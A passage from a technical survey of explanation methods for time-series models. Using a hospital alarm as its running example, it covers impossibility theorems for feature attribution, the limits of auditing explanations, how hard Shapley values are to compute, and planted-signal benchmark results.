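The method changes values only slightly, so it tests the model more narrowly than removal does. Even if a 5% rise in yesterday's peak barely affects the forecast, removing the peak might still change it greatly. The formula is for positive values, so it suits electricity loads better than temperatures in Celsius, which can fall below zero.

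A counterfactual for a forecast needs a target, because there is no decision to reverse. For example, a grid operator might ask what would have kept the forecast for tomorrow's peak below 900 megawatts. Schlegel and Seidl leave forecasting to future research, but Wang and colleagues had already published a method for it in 2023. It changes the input until the forecast lies within limits set by the user. The method uses the model's gradients, so it again cannot be applied to a model that can only be queried.

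Some newer forecasting models make it easier to remove inputs. Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, accepts inputs marked as missing, so nobody has to invent a replacement value. In 2026, researchers explaining forecasts of electricity load masked its inputs this way and computed exact SHAP values in about five seconds. An exact calculation is this fast only when there are few units, as with the alarm's ten channels.

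Masking avoids the false cardiac arrest that zeros could produce in the alarm, and it works through queries if the provider lets users mark values as missing. Like the conditional choice, masking may give the temperature less credit than replacing it with a value from another day would, because the model can infer some of the missing temperature from the past load. The model may also behave oddly when most of its inputs are missing, unless its training included many such cases.

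## What theorems show about the limits of explanations

Several theorems show limits on what people can learn about a model from explanations. Most of them assume that the explanation method's calculations are exact, so better estimates and faster computers won't remove these limits.

### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose that an explanation of the hospital alarm gives a patient's potassium an attribution of −0.08. A nurse might conclude that potassium is lowering the score and that a higher reading would lower it further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that conclusions like this are unreliable for any method with two properties:

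- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over some background data: Σ φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- A method is linear if it treats additive models input by input. When a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Lundberg and Lee use the term "local accuracy" for completeness with the average output as the starting value. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

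Even for a model with a single input, a correct attribution may not show which way the output would move if the input changed. Let f(x) = x², and let the background data be spread evenly from −1 to 1, so that the average output is 1/3. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.25, and completeness fixes the attribution at 0.25 − 1/3 ≈ −0.08. The attribution is negative because the output is below average, yet raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output from 0.25 to 0.36.

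The model f(x) = −x/6 gets exactly the same attribution at x = 0.5, but its output falls as x rises. Someone who sees only the −0.08 therefore can't tell whether the output rises or falls with x. An attribution of zero can also mislead, because at x = 0.577 the attribution for x² is zero although the output is rising faster than x. In the alarm, risk plotted against potassium has a similar shape to x², since both very low and very high potassium are risky.

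The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Imagine a user who has a rule for turning an attribution into a verdict, either "raising this input raises the output" or "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the probability that the rule says "raises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it says "lowers" when that is true. Both refer to the model for which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

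specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "lowers" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better. The same bound holds for other pairs of behaviour, such as an output that changes with an input and one that does not.

The proof builds two models that no such rule can tell apart:

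1. Choose how the output should behave near the patient's potassium reading, for example rising steadily between 4.8 and 5.2, and let the model ignore all other inputs.
2. By linearity and completeness, potassium's attribution is now the output at the patient's reading minus the average output. Changing the output for readings far from 5.0 changes the average but not the behaviour near 5.0, so the attribution can take any value at all.
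3. Build a second model whose output falls between 4.8 and 5.2, and adjust it far from 5.0 until potassium has the same attribution as in the first model.

The user's rule receives the same number in both cases, so if it outputs "lowers" with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

The proof assumes that the background data include readings outside the chosen range, and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend as required. Neural networks of moderate size are, but linear models aren't. In a linear model, anyone who knows an input's average can work out its weight from its attribution.

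### Do trained networks behave this way?

Bilodeau and colleagues give two arguments that the problem isn't confined to the contrived models in the proof, which training may never produce. The first uses a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, and with background data for which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models.

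They also tested trained networks on five standard tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 examples. To find the true answers, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether one could tell from the attributions which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

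SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, an average of gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and LIME. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to describe their behavior well.

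These results are strong evidence against a common way of reading attributions, but they don't show that the attributions were miscalculated. The test for direction treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, which a high Shapley value doesn't guarantee. People do draw such conclusions from Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. LIME's better results may not hold at its default settings, because the tests sampled records very close to the original, while LIME's default kernel is wide.

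### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model about it. If a nurse wants to know whether the alarm would have stayed silent with a potassium of 4.5, one query answers the question without any attribution.

Answering a question about a whole range of values takes more queries and an extra assumption. Suppose the alarm's score can't change by more than 0.02 for each unit of blood pressure, and an engineer wants to know whether any rise of up to 20 units would change the score. The engineer tries rises of 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5. Every rise in the range is within 2.5 units of one of these, so if all four leave the score unchanged, no rise in the range can change it by more than 0.05.

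Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a version with random queries, in which the chance of missing an effect shrinks exponentially as the number of queries grows. The number of queries needed rises very quickly when several inputs are tested at once. In one of their examples, testing whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 queries to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity and no false positives. Testing all 480 of the alarm's readings together this way would be impractical.

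The assumption that the score can change only so fast is also hard to check from outside. A random forest has no such limit because its output changes in jumps, and a hospital that only sends queries can't know whether the vendor's network has one. Direct queries are therefore most useful for narrow questions about particular changes.

### When an explanation rules something out

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover anchors or counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues use a broader test that covers both. They ask whether people can use an explanation to learn anything about the model's other predictions.

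Their definition starts with the set of all models that a user considers possible, such as all decision trees. When the user sees a score of 0.86 for bed 12, every model that would have given a different score drops out. When the user sees the explanation, every model that would have produced a different explanation drops out too. Now draw some new patients at random, and list all the combinations of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it makes this list shorter. In symbols, it is informative if

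P( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

where F_predict is the set of models left after the prediction, F_explain is the set left after the explanation, and |S means that only their outputs for the random sample S count.

An explanation can exclude a few models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at the patient's readings excludes only trees that split exactly there. Moving the split slightly in any of these trees gives one that is still possible and makes the same predictions for everyone in the sample.

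Günther and colleagues obtain the following results.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with a limit on how steep they are | Smooth functions with limits on their steepness and on how fast it changes |
| Interventional Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known limit on depth |
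| Anchor with precision of 100% | None of the types studied | Trees of any depth |
| Any input that gets a different decision | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| The closest input that gets a different decision | None of the types studied | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions |

Perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals do well because each guarantees the decision for a whole region. If the closest record with a different decision is 15 units from the patient's, every record less than 15 units away must get the same decision as the patient. Counterfactuals from practical search programs lack this guarantee, so the ones people receive usually belong in the row above.

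Shapley values fail for deep trees because they depend on only some of the model's outputs. The interventional values for bed 12 depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one reading with bed 12. A deep tree can isolate each new patient in a tiny region and give that patient any score without changing the Shapley values for bed 12. The proof assumes measurements so fine that no two patients share a reading. Hospital monitors round their readings, so many patients do share them, and the result applies less exactly to a real ward.

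The negative results for gradients, Shapley values and weak counterfactuals hold even when any finite number of explanations is collected, and so does the result for imperfect anchors if the anchors don't overlap. This goes against the common practice of averaging many local explanations to learn about a model as a whole.

### How much the worst case matters

The main objection is again that a set of possible models may contain many that training would never produce. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues, Günther and colleagues don't test trained models, but their paper contains several replies. The negative results cover ordinary types of model, such as trees and continuous functions. They hold even when the provider is honest and the calculation is exact. The user can also use any knowledge about training to narrow the set of possible models, so an explanation can become informative if the user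 knows that training produces only simple models. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that providers supply information about a model's complexity or stability with each explanation.

Although that is a good answer in principle, the information may be hard to get. A vendor can easily report the depth of a decision tree, but may not know a useful limit on how quickly a large neural network's output changes.

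The definition is also easy to meet. The proof for trees with limited depth relies on samples with more points than the tree can have leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 leaves. An explanation could therefore count as informative even if it ruled out only some combination of scores for more than a million patients taken together.

In another respect the definition is too strict, because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. If an anchor has a precision of 97% and 20 new patients have records that satisfy its rule, all 20 could logically be exceptions, so the anchor counts as uninformative. But if the 20 are a random sample of such records, the probability of this is 0.03²⁰, or about 3 in 10³¹, and a user would be right to expect the alarm to sound for nearly all of them. Günther and colleagues leave a definition based on high probability to future research.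 Under the current one, an "uninformative" explanation can still be useful.

They agree that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They are concerned about high-stakes decisions, where people need conclusions they can rely on.

### Checking explanations from outside

A provider can make explanations misleading, so recipients may want to check them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data this takes. In one of their examples, a company uses a model to screen job applications and gives each applicant a decision and an explanation. The applicants pool these but can't submit applications of their own choosing.

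Each explanation consists of a region around one person's record and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who satisfies its conditions, and the rule is that they all get the same decision. The auditor looks for other people in the region and counts how often the rule fails to predict the model's decisions about them. The auditor uses these counts to estimate what share of explanations have an error rate above a limit γ.

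The amount of data depends mainly on λ, the share of the population inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing procedure there is a model and a set of explanations that will defeat it if the number of records is below about

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. With fewer records, the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. For small ε, the number of records required is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The paper also describes a procedure that succeeds with a number of records proportional to 1/λ, apart from minor factors, so λ does determine how hard the task is.

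If an anchor covers 3% of patients, 1,000 records will include about 30 that the auditor can compare with it. But the same 1,000 records will almost certainly include nobody else from a region that covers one patient in a million, so the auditor would have no other records to check the explanation against.

Regions can become this small when there are many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data on three nested spheres, where the middle sphere gets one decision and the other two get the opposite one. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or its region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one record in 19,683 with ten inputs, and less than one in 10²²⁸ with 480.

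The figure for 480 inputs doesn't apply to the alarm, because patients' records aren't arranged in spheres and autocorrelation makes them far less varied than 480 independent numbers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do expect tiny regions for images, where gradient methods and LIME produce explanations specific to one picture. Their results don't cover Shapley values, which have no obvious region.

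The hospital is in a better position than the job applicants because it can alter a record slightly and query the alarm again. It can create as many nearby records as it wants this way, although some may be unrealistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who receive only decisions and explanations can't verify them in complex settings, and that an independent auditor needs more access to the model. Being able to choose queries would be a modest form of such access.

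### How hard exact Shapley values are to compute

The alarm has too many readings to calculate its exact Shapley values by trying every group of inputs. For many models, there is probably no other exact method that is always fast. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that computing exact values for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Even finding out whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve problems like these in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

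Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove this kind of hardness for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Their proof uses completeness, the property that the Shapley values for a sequence add up to the network's output minus its average output over all possible sequences. A fast way to compute the Shapley values would therefore also give the average quickly. If the network outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, the average is above zero only if at least one sequence sets off the alarm, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a sequence exists is NP-hard.

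The difficulty depends on both the model and the replacement values. The table summarises the results for data from a hidden Markov model, a standard description of series in which an unobserved state changes step by step and produces the readings. "Fast" means polynomial time.

| Model | One fixed baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Many trees whose outputs add up | Fast | Fast | Hard |
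| Many trees that vote on a category | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Weighted automaton | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Recurrent network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A weighted automaton is a simple sequence model that keeps a short list of numbers and multiplies it by a fixed table for each symbol it reads. That list holds everything the model carries forward, so an algorithm can work through the sequence step by step instead of trying every group of inputs.

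Other studies have found that a chain-like structure makes exact calculation feasible. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for weighted automata when each value depends only on the previous one, and notes that the method extends to dependence on a few previous values. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for tensor trains, models that multiply a chain of small tables together. If the tables can be connected in any pattern, the problem is #P-hard again.

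Hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. Boetius and colleagues rely on this in VeriSHAP, an algorithm that calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on a Shapley value. To find the value for an input such as heart rate, it puts all the groups of other inputs into one batch and calculates limits on how much adding heart rate could change the output for any group in the batch. It then splits the batch into groups with and without another input, such as blood pressure, and repeats this until the limits on the Shapley value are close enough.

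In the simplified alarm with two inputs, adding heart rate raises the score by 0.2 if the blood pressure is unknown and by 0.6 if it is known. Before any split, the algorithm can at best narrow the Shapley value to between 0.2 and 0.6. After one split, each half has a single possible effect and a weight of one half, so the exact value is 0.4. For a linear model, the algorithm needs no splits because an input's effect is the same for every group.

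Boetius and colleagues report that VeriSHAP can handle far more possible groups than earlier exact methods for neural networks. In the worst case, it still has to examine every group. It also needs the network's weights, so a hospital couldn't run it on the vendor's alarm. It may be most useful for testing faster estimators against exact answers.

For most users, the difficulty of computing exact Shapley values is a smaller problem than the ones Bilodeau and colleagues describe. Users can estimate the values by sampling, or group the inputs to shorten the exact calculation. But even with an exact value for potassium, a nurse wouldn't know how the model's prediction would change if the potassium rose.

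### Two readings that always move together

Autocorrelation raises a further difficulty, which is to decide what the correct attribution would be. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes two conditions that any attribution for a time series should meet:

- If two models give the same output for every input that can occur in real data, they should get the same attributions.
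- If an input adds no information about the output once all the other inputs are known, its attribution should be zero.

Both seem reasonable, but the usual kinds of Shapley value can't meet them even in a very small example. The example is a series with two steps in which the second value is always half the first, so x₂ = 0.5x₁. x₁ and x₂ both average zero, and in this case x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Model A outputs x₂, and Model B outputs 2x₂ − 0.5x₁. The two models always agree on real data, because 0.5x₁ equals x₂ there. In this case both output 1.

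| | Conditional value of x₁ | Conditional value of x₂ | Interventional value of x₁ | Interventional value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B: 2x₂ − 0.5x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |

With the conditional choice, the two inputs share the credit equally, as the heart rate and the pulse did, because each value can be worked out from the other. With the interventional choice, each input gets its own term in the formula. For Model B these terms are −0.5 × 2 = −1 and 2 × 1 = 2.

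Conditional values meet the first condition because the two models get the same attributions. They fail the second because x₁ gets 0.5, although it adds nothing once x₂ is known. Interventional values fail the first condition because x₁ gets 0 in Model A and −1 in Model B. The second condition requires 0, so they meet it only in Model A.

The second condition is too strict for this example. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds nothing either, so both attributions would have to be zero and would add up to 0 instead of 1. No complete method could therefore meet the condition. The conditions work better if x₂ is half of x₁ plus random noise. If the noise can take any value, every pair of readings is possible, so two continuous models that agree on all possible data must be the same model. Interventional values then meet both conditions, while conditional values still give x₁ credit in Model A.

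The practical problem remains even with a little noise. If x₂ is almost exactly half of x₁, Models A and B give almost the same outputs on all real data, so training on such data gives little reason to prefer one model to the other. Their interventional values still differ as much as before. Neighbouring readings in a patient's record are often as closely related as x₁ and x₂.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* also reports tests of existing methods on two-step series. The table shows the overall score that each method gave to the first step. In the first two tests the second value included noise, and in the third it was an exact multiple of the first value.

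| Method | Model uses only x₂ (correct score: 0) | Model uses both (correct score: above 0) | Model mentions x₁ but matches x₂ on real data (correct score: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
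| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The paper considers FIT, WinIT and Dynamask the most promising because they replace values with ones that fit the rest of the series. The results don't fully support this view. FIT and WinIT always gave the first step a score of zero, even when the model used it. Dynamask got all three right only because a score of 0.01 counts as above zero, but the same score counts as an error for TS-MULE.

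The paper's theoretical claim about SHAP is also too broad. According to its proof sketch, autocorrelation makes both conditional and interventional values credit a first step that the model does not use. Model A shows that this is wrong for interventional values, and the paper's own test of KernelSHAP gave 0.00. The example does establish that neither kind of value gives the paper's intended answer in every case.

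The paper instead proposes a table with a separate score for the effect of each channel at each past step on each forecast channel, taking all other inputs into account. A forecaster with the alarm's ten channels and 48 hours of input would need 4,800 scores for a single forecast hour. Nobody has yet found a way to calculate the scores that meets both conditions, and the paper calls this the central open problem.

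### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which of the two kinds of Shapley value to use. Some want explanations to be true to the data, so that they depend only on what the model does with records that could occur. Others want them to be true to the model, so that an input gets credit only if the model uses it.

The case for being true to the data is that Models A and B are the same for every practical purpose. The interventional value of −1 for x₁ in Model B suggests that a high first reading lowers the output, but on real data a higher first reading always comes with a higher output.

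Günther and colleagues prove a result that supports this side for models with two inputs whose outputs are constant within each square of a grid and average zero. If the two inputs are always equal in real data, interventional Shapley values are completely uninformative, because adjusting the model's outputs for unequal inputs can produce the required Shapley values without changing any prediction on real data. When the data cover the whole grid, Shapley values are informative for these models.

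Supporters of being true to the model object that conditional values give credit to inputs the model ignores. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lending model uses race. If the model uses only income, but race correlates with income, conditional values would give race some of the credit, and the regulator might wrongly accuse the lender of using race. When inputs are related, conditional values also aren't linear in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues require, since linearity would give x₁ zero in Model A, so their theorem doesn't cover them. But with a single input the two choices are identical, so the example of x² still applies to both.

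Conditional values require a good estimate of how all the inputs depend on each other, and they can be hard to compute even for a single decision tree. Interventional values need only a set of past records to draw replacements from.

The right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the use, as sensor faults show. Suppose a loose sensor records x₂ as 0 while x₁ is still 2. Model A now outputs 0 and Model B outputs −1, although the two models were the same in practice while the sensors worked. An engineer preparing for faults needs the interventional values, which show that Model B relies on both readings, even if a doctor would prefer the conditional ones. If the two sets of values differ a lot, the inputs are closely related, and the interventional values may depend heavily on what the model does with records that never occur.

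## What tests with planted signals show

Theorems show that explanation methods must fail for some models, but not how often they fail for the models people train. Real data rarely come with correct explanations to check against, so researchers create artificial time series, add a pattern at known places (a planted signal), and check whether explanation methods detect it.

### How the tests work

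For the hospital alarm, a test could begin with thousands of invented records that contain only noise. In half of them, the researchers raise the heart rate and lower the blood pressure from hour 40 to hour 44. They then train a model to tell the two halves apart. If it does well on new records, it has presumably learned to use the planted signal, since the two halves don't differ in any other way. Each record has 480 cells, one for each channel at each time step. The signal takes up ten of them, and a good explanation should mark those ten and few others.

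Two measures describe how well it does this:

- Precision is the share of the marked cells that contain the signal.
- Recall is the share of the cells with the signal that the explanation marks.

Suppose an explanation marks all ten channels from hour 40 to hour 44. Its recall is 100% because it includes the whole signal, but its precision is only 20% because just 10 of the 50 cells it marks belong to the signal. An explanation that marks only the heart rate at hours 40 and 41 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

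Most methods give scores instead of marks, so researchers must choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off marks more cells, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. To avoid depending on one cut-off, researchers often plot precision against recall at every cut-off and report the area under the curve. The area is 1 if every cell that contains the signal scores higher than every cell that doesn't. For random scores, it is roughly the share of cells that contain the signal, which is 0.02 in this example.

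### A benchmark of 70 datasets

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, were the first to use planted signals to compare many explanation methods and networks on series with several channels. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. They generated the background with one of seven random processes, from pure noise to waves and strongly autocorrelated series. In most datasets, they planted the signal by adding 1 to certain cells for one class and subtracting 1 for the other.

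They combined ten layouts of planted cells with seven backgrounds to make 70 datasets. Four layouts put the signal in a rectangular box, either always in the middle or in a different place in each series. The large boxes covered more than 35% of the cells and the small ones less than 10%. Four other layouts imitated rare events, with a signal in most channels for a short time or in a few channels for most of the time. In the last two, the classes differed only in where the signal was.

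Ismail and colleagues trained four network designs: an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM that can also use inputs from other time steps, a Transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the series. They explained the predictions with ten methods. Six used gradients, three replaced or shuffled inputs, and one estimated Shapley values by sampling. As a control, they picked a method at random and shuffled its scores. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

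They found that scores drop very steeply from one rank to the next, so they counted each cell by its score:

precision = total score of marked planted cells / total score of all marked cells

recall = total score of marked planted cells / total score of all planted cells

The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every channel at those steps, as in the explanation that marked 50 cells. A nurse reading such an explanation would learn that something important happened around hour 42, but not whether it was in the blood pressure or the temperature.

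The network design affected precision and recall more than the method did, and no method was clearly the best. When Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring cells with fresh background values, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell about as fast as it did with the random control. A hospital therefore can't assume a method that worked on one vendor's network will work on another's.

In the replacement test, the methods that made accuracy fall fastest usually had the lowest precision and recall. Judging an explanation by how much a deletion reduces accuracy can therefore be misleading.

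Ismail and colleagues blame the mixing of time and channels. They fed images of handwritten digits to a TCN in several forms. The explanations were easy to interpret when each image was a single channel of 784 steps, but harder when it was two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. Explanations were also clear for an image network that received the whole grid at once. But Ismail and colleagues advise against simply treating time series as images, because the model can become less accurate. They couldn't say exactly why the mixing causes trouble.

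### Scoring the time step before the channel

Since the methods were better at finding time steps than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed separating the two tasks. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, run the attribution method again, and add up how much all the scores change. Repeat this for every time step.
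2. At each time step where the total change is above a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes again.
3. Multiply the two totals to get the new score for the cell.

Suppose a record has two channels and two hours, and the signal is in the heart rate at hour 2. The threshold is 0.5.

| Cell | Original score | Change when the whole hour is zero | Change when only this cell is zero | New score |
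|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, hour 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0 |
| Blood pressure, hour 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0 |
| Heart rate, hour 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Blood pressure, hour 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The original scores make the two readings at hour 2 look almost equally important. But removing the heart rate changes the whole explanation, while removing the blood pressure hardly affects it. After rescaling, the heart rate scores eight times as high as the blood pressure.

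The actual gains were smaller. For plain gradients on a TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Switching from plain gradients to Deep SHAP, a faster approximation of SHAP for neural networks, helped less, with scores of 0.344 and 0.288. All these scores are far below the maximum of 1. Rescaling did not improve SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

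The procedure can work through queries alone if the underlying method does, but it needs many. For the alarm, it would run the method 48 times to test the hours, then ten more times for each hour above the threshold. If five hours passed, that would be 98 runs. With LIME at 5,000 queries a run, this comes to 490,000 queries, or nearly 14 hours at a tenth of a second each. Another version tests each hour and each channel only once, which takes 58 runs, but it assumes that the channels' relative importance is the same at every hour.

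Zero is also a convenient replacement value in these datasets because it lies halfway between the signals of the two classes. It would be a worse choice for hospital records in their original units.

### Later benchmarks

*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) added a dataset with known informative parts and adjustable difficulty. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes a dataset modelled on it. Each series has 500 time steps of slow waves, with two 100-step blocks of faster waves added at random places. The frequency of each block is between 10 and 50, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. One block is rarely enough to determine the class, so the model has to find both and combine them, which is harder than noticing that some cells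 have higher values than usual.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, instead made the series as simple as possible. Each had one channel, 150 time steps and one planted shape: a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. Both classes had the same kind of shape, but its height or length differed between them. Baer and colleagues rescaled the area under the precision-recall curve so that random scores get 0 and perfect scores get 1.

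Even here, the results were mediocre. Explanations of the InceptionTime network scored about 0.34 on average, and those of the ResNet network about 0.19. The three methods' averages were closer together, at 0.30 for plain gradients, 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for occlusion, which replaces inputs and measures the change in output. So the network again mattered more than the method. When the classes differed in the length of a trend, ResNet was 93% accurate, yet no method scored above 0.13.

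Signal strength also affected the scores. Occlusion on ResNet scored 0.681 for the class with tall waves and 0.308 for the class with low ones. If this holds for hospital models, explanations will be least reliable for patients with faint signs, who are probably the ones nurses most need help with.

Baer and colleagues also compared these scores with a deletion test on the same series. The two were at most weakly correlated, with coefficients between −0.18 and 0.29. The planted-signal scores were better for the class with the taller or longer shape in seven of eight datasets, while the deletion-test scores were better for the other class in six. A good deletion-test result is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has found the right cells, yet researchers usually have no other kind of test for real data.

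Until recently, each team wrote its own program to generate series, which made results hard to compare. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a free software package that all teams can use instead. A user chooses a background and a shape for each class, and the package adds them together, records where the shape is, and scores explanations against that record. Its eight measures differ greatly in strictness. The easiest to pass checks only whether the highest-scoring cell is inside the planted shape, so an explanation can pass with every other cell wrong. The package is for running tests and doesn't itself rank any methods.

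### How well newer methods do

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) published some of the most recent scores in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*. Their method, TimeX++, trains one network to select the important cells and another to fill in the rest with realistic values, while keeping the classifier's answer the same. They tested it on four artificial datasets, all with a Transformer as the classifier. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

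| Method | FreqShapes (1 channel) | SeqComb-UV (1 channel) | LowVar (2 channels) | SeqComb-MV (4 channels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.947 | 0.759 |
| TimeX, its predecessor | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.688 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.869 | 0.330 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.167 | 0.281 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.139 | 0.314 |

TimeX++ is clearly the best, and its lead over integrated gradients is largest with four channels, where Ismail and colleagues would have expected the most trouble. Two other newer methods, WinIT and Dynamask, did worse than integrated gradients on every dataset, even though they were designed for time series.

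On the four-channel data, TimeX++ had an average precision of 0.878 and an average recall of 0.391. These figures are averages over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, so they depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, and a low recall doesn't necessarily mean that the method missed most of the signal. An explanation that gave every planted cell 0.4 and every other cell 0 would rank the cells perfectly and still have an average recall of 0.4. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the scores.

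Training TimeX++ normally requires the classifier's gradients, so the hospital couldn't use it on the vendor's alarm. WinIT would work on the alarm, but it scored lowest of the five methods on the four-channel data.

Kim and Park tested six Shapley methods that only need to query the model, including their own GroupSegment-SHAP. They used artificial series with 12 channels and 100 time steps, and planted the signal in one or two blocks that each covered a group of channels for a stretch of time. They measured overlap by dividing the number of cells that were both marked by the explanation and part of the planted signal by the number that were either. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, and SequenceSHAP, which scores stretches of time, averaged 0.324. The other four, including KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, averaged between 0.080 and 0.085. If an explanation marks as many cells as the researchers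 planted, an overlap of 0.403 means that about 57% of the marked cells are right.

Kim and Park acknowledge that this test may favour their method. They planted the signal in groups of channels over segments of time, the same units that GroupSegment-SHAP scores. A method that scores single cells has to find the same block piece by piece. The result is good evidence that GroupSegment-SHAP can recover such blocks, but it doesn't show whether real signs of illness come in blocks.

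The newer methods have therefore narrowed the gap that Ismail and colleagues found, at least on simple series and for people with access to gradients, but the gap is still wide for people who can only query the model.

### Planted causes in a forecast

The paper on IB-Forecast by Zheng and colleagues includes a planted-signal test for forecasting. The model sees 96 time steps of four channels and forecasts the next 24. Each channel has its own level and a repeating cycle, plus some slower and faster waves that have no effect on the future. Half the channels, chosen at random, also contain an event that changes what happens next. There are three versions of the test:

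- In the pulse version, the event is a bump lasting six time steps.
- In the decoy version, a weaker and noisier copy of the bump also appears elsewhere in the channel. Marking the copy counts as an error.
- In the trend version, the event is a slope lasting 24 time steps.

The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen planted cell ranks above a randomly chosen unplanted one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

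| Explanation | Pulse | Decoy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp's own | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 |
| TFT's own | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |
| Random scores | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

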